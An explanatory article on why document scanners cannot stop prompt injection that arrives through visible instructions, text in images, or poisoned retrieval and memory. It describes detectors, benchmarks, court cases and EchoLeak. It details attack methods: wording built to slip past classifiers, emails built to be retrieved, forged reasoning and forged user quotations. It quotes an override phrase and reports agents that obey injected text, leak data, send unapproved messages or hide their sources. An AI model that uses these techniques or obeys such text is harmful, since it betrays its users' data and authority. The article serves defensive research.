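# What document scanning cannot catch in prompt injection: visible instructions, text in images, and poisoned retrieval and memory

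## What is a document scanner asked to stop?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most AI assistants. An attacker with no authority over the model writes text that makes it act against the wishes of its user or operator. The text can be in a web page, an email, a product review or a PDF. Many organisations therefore run a document scanner, a program that inspects a file before a model reads it and then passes, cleans or blocks it. How much a scanner can stop depends on why models follow instructions in the documents they read, and on what happens to a file after the scan.

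### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text about four characters long, and predicts the next one. An application builds that sequence from the developer's system prompt, which sets out the model's job, followed by the user's request and the text of any document the task involves. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as one continuous stream.

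Developers use role tags to mark which parts of the stream are system text, user text and tool output. System text outranks user text, and tool output should inform the model without commanding it. Developers also train models to respect this ranking, as OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes. But the ranking is learned behavior, and no built-in mechanism enforces it. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice, but "they do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

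In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries largely solved this problem by passing the user's input to the database separately, so that the engine can never interpret it as a command. Prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey because it has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token.

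Ye and colleagues looked for the confusion inside the models. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They used the same training text under every tag, so the probes could learn only the tags' effect. They then took a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags, including passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning. The style of those passages outweighed their tags. The probes gave them an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, the same as under the correct tags, and a 2% probability of being user text.

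Current models ignore many crude injections, but they do so less reliably when the wording resembles a trusted source, and attackers can choose their wording accordingly. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a secret file. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted, was 0–2% for most of the models tested and 26% for the weakest. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to 56–70%.

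### Who the attacker is

Microsoft distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places it in content that the model reads on an innocent user's behalf. Document scanners exist mainly to stop the indirect form.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. According to the paper, an attacker can also leave instructions on a public page for a search to fetch, email them to an assistant that processes the inbox, or plant them in a collection of documents. The paper also describes two routes that limit what a file scan can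 catch. Instructions can be placed inside an image, as in an example built for the paper, and an injection copied into an assistant's memory could persist from one session to the next.

The consequences depend on what the model can access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes two examples. In the milder one, an apartment listing gets an assistant to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. In the worse one, an email gets an assistant to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case similar to the second, a vulnerability called EchoLeak through which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

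### The path of one quotation

A hypothetical manufacturing company uses an agent, a language model that can operate tools, to help with purchasing. The agent reads suppliers' quotations, searches the company's internal files and sends email. A new supplier emails a quotation for steel brackets as a PDF.

When the file arrives, the mail system hands it to the document scanner. If the file passes, a loader parses it, extracting the text and keeping details such as the source, page number and date (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). For a PDF, the loader may take just the text layer, which is the characters stored in the file, not the picture of the page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injections in retrieved web content, handles PDFs this way. The text layer omits words that appear only in a logo or photograph. To recover them, the system needs optical character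 recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into characters, or a model that accepts images directly.

The software next splits the text into passages. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists common passage sizes of about 500 to 1,024 tokens, usually with some overlap so that a sentence at the edge keeps its context. Microsoft recommends 512 tokens with a 25% overlap for Azure AI Search, so each new passage begins 384 tokens after the start of the last, and a 3,000-token quotation becomes eight passages. The system then handles each passage separately, and a paragraph about payment terms may be in a different passage from the letterhead that showed who wrote it.

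An embedding model *f* then turns each passage *c* into an embedding *f(c)*, a fixed-length vector of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages about similar things tend to get vectors that lie close together. A database stores each vector with its text and source details. The system does all the work from parsing to storage, called ingestion, once per file.

Weeks later, a buyer might ask the agent which supplier offers the best terms on brackets. The system embeds the question with the same model and fetches the stored passages with the nearest vectors, typically a handful. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* tests three, five and ten. Answering from fetched passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application combines the system prompt, the buyer's question and the passages into a prompt, so a paragraph by the new supplier may appear between a competitor's price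 list and an internal memo.

The model replies or takes an action, such as running another search or drafting and sending an email. Afterwards, the agent may write a note about the supplier into agent memory, the store of notes, summaries and past examples that it reads in later sessions. That note never passes through a scanner at the mail gateway, because the agent wrote it.

### What the scanner has to go on

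When a supplier's file arrives, the scanner has the whole file and perhaps the sender's address. The buyer hasn't asked a question yet, and nobody knows which other passages will appear beside the supplier's text. A separate system holds the list of actions the agent may take.

The same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sent it and what the agent can do. A request to "send the current drawings to our engineering office" is routine when it comes from an approved contractor but suspicious when it comes from a stranger, and it does no harm if the agent cannot send anything. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A scanner at the gateway inspects sources but has no information about the sinks.

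OpenAI concludes that filters sorting inputs into malicious and ordinary usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email about a company restructuring, reported by outside researchers in 2025 and written as a polite list of follow-up tasks. In testing, it worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user made one particular request. This result covers one email and one request, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general, but the email reads much like the correspondence a purchasing department gets every day.

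Some products also check text at later points. Microsoft lets customers run its Prompt Shields detector on what tools return as well as on what users submit, so the check happens closer to when the text is used. Coverage varies by product. According to Google Cloud, its Model Armor scanner screens only the first prompt and the final response when connected to the Gemini Enterprise assistant, not the steps in between.

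### Three jobs under one name

Products sold as document scanning do one or more of three quite different things.

A hidden-text check looks for text that software can extract from a file but a person cannot see on the rendered page, such as white letters on a white background or zero-width characters. The web-content version in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* neutralises hidden and off-screen elements, strips invisible characters and deliberately preserves everything visible. This kind of check suits the CV with the concealed command. It tests whether a reader could see the words, regardless of their meaning.

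An injection classifier is a model that reads text for its meaning and scores how likely the text is to be a prompt injection. Prompt Shields, for example, returns a verdict of detected or not detected, and its documentation lists the kinds of command it looks for, such as those that gather information or defraud the user. Model Armor includes another classifier and reads PDFs, Word documents, presentations and spreadsheets. The customer has to pick a threshold. A low one catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* suggests starting the injection filter at medium, or for Gemini Enterprise at high, which flags only near-certain cases. According to the same page, Model Armor does not screen images embedded in files, decode text in encodings such as Base64, or consider the conversation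 history when it judges a request.

Cleaning software takes a file apart and rebuilds it without active or invisible parts, whether or not the file is malicious. Vendors call this content disarm and reconstruction. Glasswall rebuilds every file to the specification of its format without trying to identify malicious code. By default, Fortinet strips active content, such as macros, from Office files and PDFs. Dangerzone, a free tool for journalists, goes further by rendering the document into pixels in an isolated environment and making a new PDF from the picture. "It's almost like printing the document and then scanning it back in again," its developer, Micah Lee, says in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*. The process removes text that never shows on the page but keeps everything visible, as it is designed to.

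That is the right design against malware, where the danger lies in code that a reader never sees. But the ordinary sentences on the page are enough to change what a language model does, and a cleaner must keep those sentences if the file is to remain useful.

### What gets through

The bracket supplier, if dishonest, has three ways past a scanner.

The quotation could include a visible instruction, printed in ordinary type among the delivery terms, for whoever processes the offer to email the competing bids to the supplier for price matching. A hidden-text check would not flag the instruction and a cleaner would not remove it, so an injection classifier would have to distinguish it from the many legitimate requests in business documents.

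The supplier could put the same request inside a picture, such as a stamp or a product photograph. A scanner that checks only the text layer would miss the request because its words are stored as pixels, but a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read it.

The supplier could instead write a file that does its damage after it is accepted. It could contain passages written to be retrieved for a particular question and steer the answer, or a false statement about bank details that the agent saves to memory and relies on months later. Such a file may contain no commands, and the damage comes from a question, a set of neighbouring passages or a saved note that did not exist when the scanner passed the file.

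## How well do scanners find hidden instructions?

Scanners are best at finding hidden text, because hiding an instruction makes the stored file differ from the visible page. In published tests, the better tools found nearly all the hidden instructions.

### Hidden text in CVs, papers and court filings

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, traces hidden prompts in documents to March 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl put white text on his personal web page and got Microsoft's Bing to return false information about him. Later that year, journalists reported that job applicants were adding white text to their CVs. By 2025, some authors were hiding text in their preprints that asked for a positive review, and the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had found similar prompts in accepted papers.

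Murray searched for more examples and found dozens of CVs, almost all with instructions for the model to recommend the candidate. A preprint contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to include an unusual phrase, so that the authors could catch reviewers who relied on AI. A web page contained an instruction for models to delete all data.

Criminals also use hidden text. The security company Zscaler found a fake software-documentation site with instructions for coding agents to pay $3 for a licence key, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Zscaler then ran its own agent against the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment.

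People sometimes find hidden instructions without a scanner. Matthew Elliott was suing the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court without a lawyer. In July 2026, he filed motions containing instructions, in white 3-point type, that told any AI model reviewing the filing to agree with it. According to the court order quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the documents seemed to have more white space than Elliott's other filings, and a closer look revealed the text. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) adds that the judge, Walter Spader, was reading on paper when he noticed the gaps.

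The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on a ruling. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Elliott hid more text after the court gave a warning, and that Spader then withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Spader had a clue because white type leaves a visible gap on the page, whereas text placed beyond the page's edge would have left none.

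Software has reportedly caught similar attempts in Brazil. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* describes how Galileu, an AI tool used by the labour courts, detected hidden instructions in a petition. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports a second detection in Bahia. Such cases become known only when somebody finds the text, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed.

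### Ways to hide text

An author can hide text by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to almost nothing, placing it outside the visible page or covering it with an image. In a PDF, an author can also use text rendering mode 3, which stores characters without drawing them, or put the text in a layer that is switched off. A doctored font can hide text too, by assigning a blank shape to every letter so that an ordinary sentence in the file is invisible on the page.

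A scanner with a separate rule for each method would miss any method its developers had not thought of. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, instead looks for the mismatch that all these methods create.

### How PhantomLint checks a file

Suppose the bracket supplier's quotation contains a line of white text telling AI systems to recommend its offer. PhantomLint divides the PDF into blocks of text and uses a small embedding model to compare each stretch of words with ten known prompt phrases, such as "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". If nothing in a block closely matches any of them, PhantomLint moves on to the next block.

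When a block matches, PhantomLint finds the smallest rectangle on the page that contains it and renders only that rectangle as a picture, because a visible copy of the same phrase elsewhere on the page could mask the hidden one. The OCR program Tesseract then reads the picture. Tesseract can read some text that people cannot, such as very pale grey on white, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

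Finally, PhantomLint lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result. It raises an alarm when any of this missing text overlaps with a suspicious passage in the block. The supplier's white line is suspicious and missing from the OCR result, so it triggers an alarm. In black type it would still be suspicious, but OCR would find it and PhantomLint would pass it, as Murray intended.

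Murray made 26 test files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that covered nine ways of hiding text. PhantomLint detected the prompt in every one. He also collected 119 real documents containing prompts. The prompt was hidden from readers in 113 of them and visible in the other six. PhantomLint flagged all 113 hidden prompts and none of the visible ones.

That result is strong evidence about familiar prompts but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Murray started with 17 preprints that another researcher had already identified. He found the rest by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase that is also on PhantomLint's list. The sample was therefore unlikely to include documents with unusually worded prompts, which PhantomLint is most likely to miss.

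Murray measured false alarms by running the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all harmless, for a false positive rate of about 0.092%. Two contained non-English characters that caused OCR errors, and the third had a passage in very small type.

Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts among them, but PhantomLint found none. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts by then, or PhantomLint may have missed them. The test cannot show which happened, because Murray had no independent count of the remaining prompts.

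The check averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that rate, one laptop would need about 79 days to check 100,000 papers, although an organisation could spread the work over many machines.

### A test with harmless decoys

If researchers create all the malicious files with one program, a detector may score well by recognising that program's traces, without learning anything about attacks. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to expose this problem. It contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. Each injected file has a matched decoy, a harmless variant of the same base document. The researchers kept all versions of each document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector could not succeed by remembering documents from training.

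Their best detector combined the extracted text with evidence from the PDF's structure, such as the amount of off-page text and the number of tiny fonts. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 injected ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its recall (the share of attacks caught) was 99.8%, its precision (the share of alerts that were real) was 92.6%, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.960 out of 1.

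Detectors with only part of this evidence did much worse. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, had a recall of 0.252, so it missed about three-quarters of the injected files. The better of two models that used only structural evidence had an F1 of 0.651. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied partly on marker words their software had added to the injected files, so they rejected the result.

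The published figures suggest that nearly all of the hybrid detector's 78 false alarms were on decoys. In a separate calculation on the 973 injected files and their 973 decoys, the detector classified 95.9% of the 1,946 files correctly, which means it made 79 or 80 errors. Two of those were missed injections, leaving 77 or 78 false alarms on decoys. If both calculations used the same alarm threshold, the detector flagged about 8% of the decoys and at most one of the other 973 harmless files.

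The detector scored the injected file higher than its decoy in all 973 pairs. But a scanner at a mail gateway has no matching file to compare, so it has to check each file's score against a fixed threshold, and that threshold produced false alarms on the decoys.

The detector also performed poorly on some kinds of attack that the researchers tested separately. In acrostic attacks, where selected letters of ordinary-looking text spell out a message, it ranked the injected file above its decoy in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. With another method, which uses extremely small characters, it ranked every pair correctly but was still poor at detection, as measured by F1.

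Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that all their harmless files were synthetic one-page documents built from fourteen templates. They also note that the benchmark does not cover scanned documents, arbitrary real-world PDFs, new hiding methods or adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust the attack to it.

### When attacks are rare

Even a very low false positive rate can produce as many false alarms as real ones when few files are malicious. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and PhantomLint catches all 100. At the rate Murray measured on ICML papers, it would also flag about 92 harmless files:

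99,900 × 3/3,257 ≈ 92

The company would have 192 alerts to review, of which 52% would be real. In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious files that the scanner catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If just ten of the 100,000 files were malicious, the number of false alarms would hardly change, but only about 10% of alerts would be real.

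Murray's false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.27%, or 19 to 269 false alarms in this example. Business files may also be harder to check than conference papers because they include poor scans and documents in many languages. Non-English characters caused two of Murray's three errors.

The hybrid detector's overall false positive rate in *CrackedPDFs* was 4%. At that rate, the company would get about 4,000 false alarms, and only 2.4% of its alerts would be real. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary mail, since half the harmless files in the test were decoys. A company's number of false alarms will depend heavily on how closely its files resemble those decoys.

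Reviewers could manage 192 alerts from PhantomLint because the tool marks the words it classifies as hidden, which they can then compare with the page. A company that automatically blocked every flagged file would hold up 92 legitimate documents.

### Programs disagree about what a file contains

A hidden-text check depends on the text that its own software extracts, and different programs can extract different text from the same file.

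A PDF stores text as numeric codes. A viewer draws the page by looking up each code's shape in the font. A program that extracts the text may instead use a separate table that assigns a letter to each code, and the PDF standard does not require the shapes and letters to match. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) shows how a page can display an "R" while the table gives "A". PDFs also have an accessibility feature that lets an author attach replacement text to a passage, so a page can display "SAFE" while some programs extract "FRAUD".

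The order of the text can also differ. A file may store a table's left column before its right column, even though a person reads across the rows. Some programs reconstruct the visible order, while others follow the order in the file and can attach a value to the wrong label, even when no text is hidden.

Liu and Ming made 25 one-page PDFs, each with a different mismatch, and ran them through 16 PDF-processing programs. Nine misled Adobe Acrobat, and 22 misled Pdfium, an open-source PDF library. They also tested seven commercial AI services, counting a mismatch as successful if it worked at least once in ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 succeeded, depending on the service. The planted text consisted of false claims and wrong answers, so these figures measure what reaches a model, not whether it would follow an instruction.

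A scanner may therefore inspect one version of a document while the model receives another. PhantomLint extracts text with PyMuPDF, which is built on MuPDF, and MuPDF exposed 19 of the 25 mismatches. For the other six, PhantomLint could extract harmless text, or none, from a file that would mislead a different program. PhantomLint enlarges the page area and turns on hidden layers before extracting text, which might recover some of what is missing, but Liu and Ming did not test this.

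Matching the scanner's extraction software to the model's would help, but a customer may not know what software an AI service uses. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 mismatches through OpenAI's programming interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Gemini 3's web chat resisted all 25 mismatches in documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because it read page images. When Liu and Ming padded the documents to 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked, and the chat did not indicate that its method had changed. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) also reports that Gemini's web service appeared to read page images, while tools that read the PDF source passed hidden prompts on as ordinary text.

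Existing filters cover only some of the mismatches. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in protection against hidden prompts, removed almost invisibly small text and switched-off layers but let through many other kinds of hidden text. Liu and Ming's own scanner looks for PDF structures that could cause a mismatch. It took less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It caught all 25 test files, as expected, since Liu and Ming had written a rule for each one. Among 4,722 ordinary academic papers, it flagged 6.81% for unusual font data alone.

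Office files have similar problems. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) compared ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places in these formats where at least one program extracted content that a person could not see, and 12 where at least one left out visible content. PhantomLint can handle Word files only after they are converted to PDF. If the conversion keeps only what appears on the page, PhantomLint will not receive hidden text that the model's software still extracts from the original.

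Some of Li's attacks hide no text. In one example, an Excel cell stores the number 1,000,000 but uses a common format that displays figures in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Many extraction programs ignore the format and pass on the stored number. Attacks of this kind misled all four chat assistants that Li tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials. Because the file contains no instruction, Li classes this as misinformation rather than prompt injection, and an injection classifier has nothing to detect.

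### Hidden text that sounds innocent

PhantomLint flags text only when it is both hidden and suspicious, so an attacker can try hiding something that sounds ordinary. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how this might work. Two versions of an algebra quiz looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the text layer of the altered version also contained a sixth problem, a simple quadratic equation.

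Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare a complete answer sheet for each version. When the file included the sixth problem, which looked like ordinary homework, both solved it and noted that it did not appear on the printed page. The text layer also contained lines addressed to AI systems that looked like a prompt injection, including a request for the model's provider and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly answered the first request or complied with the second.

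The experiment was small, with one run per assistant for each version, and Howard did not test a scanner. PhantomLint might have flagged the altered quiz because of the lines addressed to AI, but a file with only the extra equation would contain nothing close to the ten phrases on PhantomLint's list. The bracket supplier could likewise add a hidden delivery condition or an extra line in the price table, and either could change how an agent compares the offers.

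A stricter scanner could flag all hidden text, whatever it says. It would catch the sixth problem but also flag harmless files, such as scanned documents, which often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. Bush and Gray recommend treating hidden text as a reason for review, since OCR and accessibility layers can be legitimate.

Liu and Ming's rules for hidden text flagged 0.48% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, about five times PhantomLint's false positive rate on ICML papers. At that rate, the company with 100,000 files would have about 480 false alarms instead of 92. The comparison is only approximate because the two collections are different.

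Another option is to keep hidden text from the model without trying to judge it. Thomson Reuters does this with its legal assistant, CoCounsel, according to the company's *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. CoCounsel runs OCR on Word and PDF files as it imports them and gives the model only the text that OCR recovers. If the OCR works as described, this would exclude both the sixth problem and Elliott's white type, but not visible instructions.

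## Why does an instruction in plain sight pass?

A hidden-text check passes visible instructions by design. If the bracket supplier prints an instruction in ordinary black type, the stored text matches the page, so the check finds nothing to flag.

When Murray tested PhantomLint on real documents, he counted the six with visible prompts (two CVs, two preprints, a blog post and an archived email) as negatives, meaning the tool should not flag them. This was reasonable because he wanted the tool to catch text that a human overseer would miss. A tool that flagged visible prompts would also flag much writing about AI security, including his own paper, which quotes many prompts as examples.

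But agents often work with no one overseeing them. To stop a visible instruction, a scanner has to decide from the wording whether the instruction is an attack, and the wording often isn't enough to tell.

### What the file leaves out

Whether an instruction is an attack depends partly on who gave it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, ranks sources by authority and assigns none to content from outsiders, however official it sounds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the danger as a permissions problem, because an agent acts with its user's authority and an injection lets an outsider exercise it.

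Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document also depends on what the user asked for. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the sentence as text to summarise, but an agent told to do whatever the document says should send the report.

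Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn these two points into a definition. Let *L* be the set of sources whose instructions led the agent to take an action *a*, and let *S* be the set of sources with authority to instruct it. Let *H*(*a*) be 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not. An indirect prompt injection has occurred when

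some source in *L* is not in *S*, and *H*(*a*) = 0.

Suppose a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe says to bake at 350°F. The recipe's author has no authority over the agent, but baking at that temperature serves the user's task, so the instruction is not an injection. An instruction in an outside document is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

A file cannot prove who wrote it, because anyone can copy a letterhead, and it cannot show what the user will later ask for. Most filters nevertheless decide from the untrusted text alone, according to Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*.

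The same file can be harmless in one use and an attack in another. A scanner that has only the file must give the same verdict both times, so it will be wrong at least once. A better model or more training data would not change this, because the input is identical in both cases.

### One form, two requests

Suppose the bracket supplier's quotation ends with a form asking for the buyer's drawings, yearly quantities and current price per bracket, followed by the line "send the completed form to this address".

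A buyer asks the agent to compare the quotation with two others. The agent should at most mention that the supplier wants a form filled in and returned. If it fills in the form from internal files and emails it, the supplier learns what a competitor charges.

By Thursday, the buyer has chosen this supplier, agreed to share the figures, and asked the agent to complete the form and return it. If the scanner had blocked the quotation or removed the line, the agent could not do what the buyer asked.

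The scanner checked the file once, when it arrived, before the buyer had made either request. Passing the file leaves the company exposed on Monday, but blocking it interferes with the buyer's request on Thursday.

The form also doesn't reveal the supplier's motives, since an honest supplier might print an identical one. If an honest supplier's form leads the agent to send the figures on Monday, nobody has attacked the company, but the figures have still left it.

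Even the user's request does not settle every case. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation, but their formula would allow it because paying for the ingredients serves the task. The answer depends on whether the task is defined as buying dinner or as buying dinner with a card the user chose.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, ran an experiment much like the Monday and Thursday example. They wrote thousands of business emails and gave each one to an email assistant under two requests. In one, the user wanted only a summary of pending messages, so the assistant should not have replied to anyone. In the other, the user wanted it to confirm receipt.

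Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied over 97% of the time when the user wanted a reply, but also about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, sent these unrequested replies 85–88% of the time. The harm was slight, since the emails only requested an acknowledgement, and both models are well behind the current leaders. But these models had access to the user's request, which a scanner at the gateway would not have.

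The emails came in pairs that differed by one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, while in the other, the sender said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two injection classifiers, given only the emails, distinguished the versions little better than chance.

### What the argument leaves open

A scanner can still be right most of the time. Suppose obeying a particular file is harmful in a share *q* of its uses. Always passing the file is then wrong in a share *q* of cases, and always blocking it is wrong in 1 − *q*, so the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. If the supplier's form causes trouble in one use out of a hundred, passing it is right 99% of the time.

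Many files are unambiguous. An order to ignore all previous instructions and email out the customer list has almost no honest use outside an article about security, and a scanner can reasonably block it. But a careful attacker will choose wording that honest people also use, so a scanner's accuracy on ordinary mail may be a poor guide to how well it would do against one.

The argument also applies only to verdicts based on the file alone. A scanner that is given the sender's address has part of the missing information, and a check run when the file is used can have the user's request as well. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that receives the user's task along with the outside text. One of the monitor's rules is that instructions necessary for the task do not count as injections.

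More context also helps agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told an agent that it could handle certain kinds of request from a particular person, then had that person ask for something else. With no earlier messages, three models carried out the request in 30–36% of cases. After a series of legitimate requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

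Even the agent may be unable to check some facts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the agent cannot check the approval, a true claim and a false one look the same, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. It therefore pays a fraudster with probability *p* and refuses an honest traveller with probability 1 − *p*, and lowering either probability raises the other by the same amount.

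The proof does not show that such cases will always exist. An agent can tell the two apart if it can verify the sender's identity, look up the approval or ask the user. How often an agent faces a claim it cannot check depends on how a company sets up the agent.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on a commercial product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security used an email to extract internal data.

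Microsoft had a classifier that was supposed to stop injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing every instruction as if it were meant for the employee who received the email, and by never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot.

The email then had to come up in a search. An email about one subject has one position among the stored embeddings, so the system fetches it only for questions close to that subject. So the researchers wrote a long email that the system would split into passages. Each passage began as a guide to a different topic, such as employee onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in the demonstration Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics.

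When an employee asked one of those questions, Copilot received the outsider's email alongside internal material. It followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information it had and include it in an answer that passed the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker had also written that the email's "recipient" should not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

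Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft had started work on a fix by April and fixed its servers in May, with no action needed from customers. The flaw's public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), appeared on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, but Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers.

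The email's instructions were disguised as ordinary business text, which is what Reddy and Gujral mean by "hidden". Anyone who opened the email could have read every word, so a hidden-text check would have found nothing.

A different classifier might have caught the EchoLeak email. Ravia considers detection difficult but not impossible, and he partly blames the failure on a shortage of realistic training examples. He also points to a warning sign in the email, which came from outside the company but told its reader to draw on information beyond the email itself. A filter that knew where the email came from could look for that.

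### Attacks that read like office work

The restructuring email that OpenAI published in March 2026 is harder to judge. The sender follows up on materials that the reader supposedly flagged in a meeting the previous Thursday, and lists three tasks. Two are routine, finalising job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance department. The third is to find an employee's name and address. The sender adds that the reader's assistant has full authority to process employee profiles and should submit these details to a compliance system.

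In the tests where this email worked half the time, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might contain information about the process for new employees. That request made the email's directions look like part of the task, because the supposed compliance system looked like one more source to check.

OpenAI's comparison with detecting a lie fits this email well. To recognise the attack, a filter would need evidence that the meeting never happened or that the company has no such compliance system. If the sender's statements were true, this could be a normal message from a colleague. The comparison fits EchoLeak less well, because its request for the most sensitive information available was suspicious whatever the facts.

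According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster uses a plausible story to get a person to do something. The company compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI likewise recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do.

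Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether an attacker could deceive an email assistant more often by revising its emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker, and the assistant ran on the same model. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. Unrevised emails had got the assistant to send a message in 0.67% of cases, but with revision the attacker succeeded in 96.7%.

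The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted part of an email thread. The assistant identified the email as an injection when the sender merely claimed to have permission, but when the same permission appeared in a forged quotation, it took it for the user's own words. The best emails also worked without changes on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

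These attackers knew the assistant's system prompt and got feedback after every attempt, advantages that a dishonest supplier would probably lack. But the forgery needs no special knowledge, and forwarded threads are common in business email.

An agent can also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A scan of the email would not have found that rule, because it came from the user.

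### Would a person notice?

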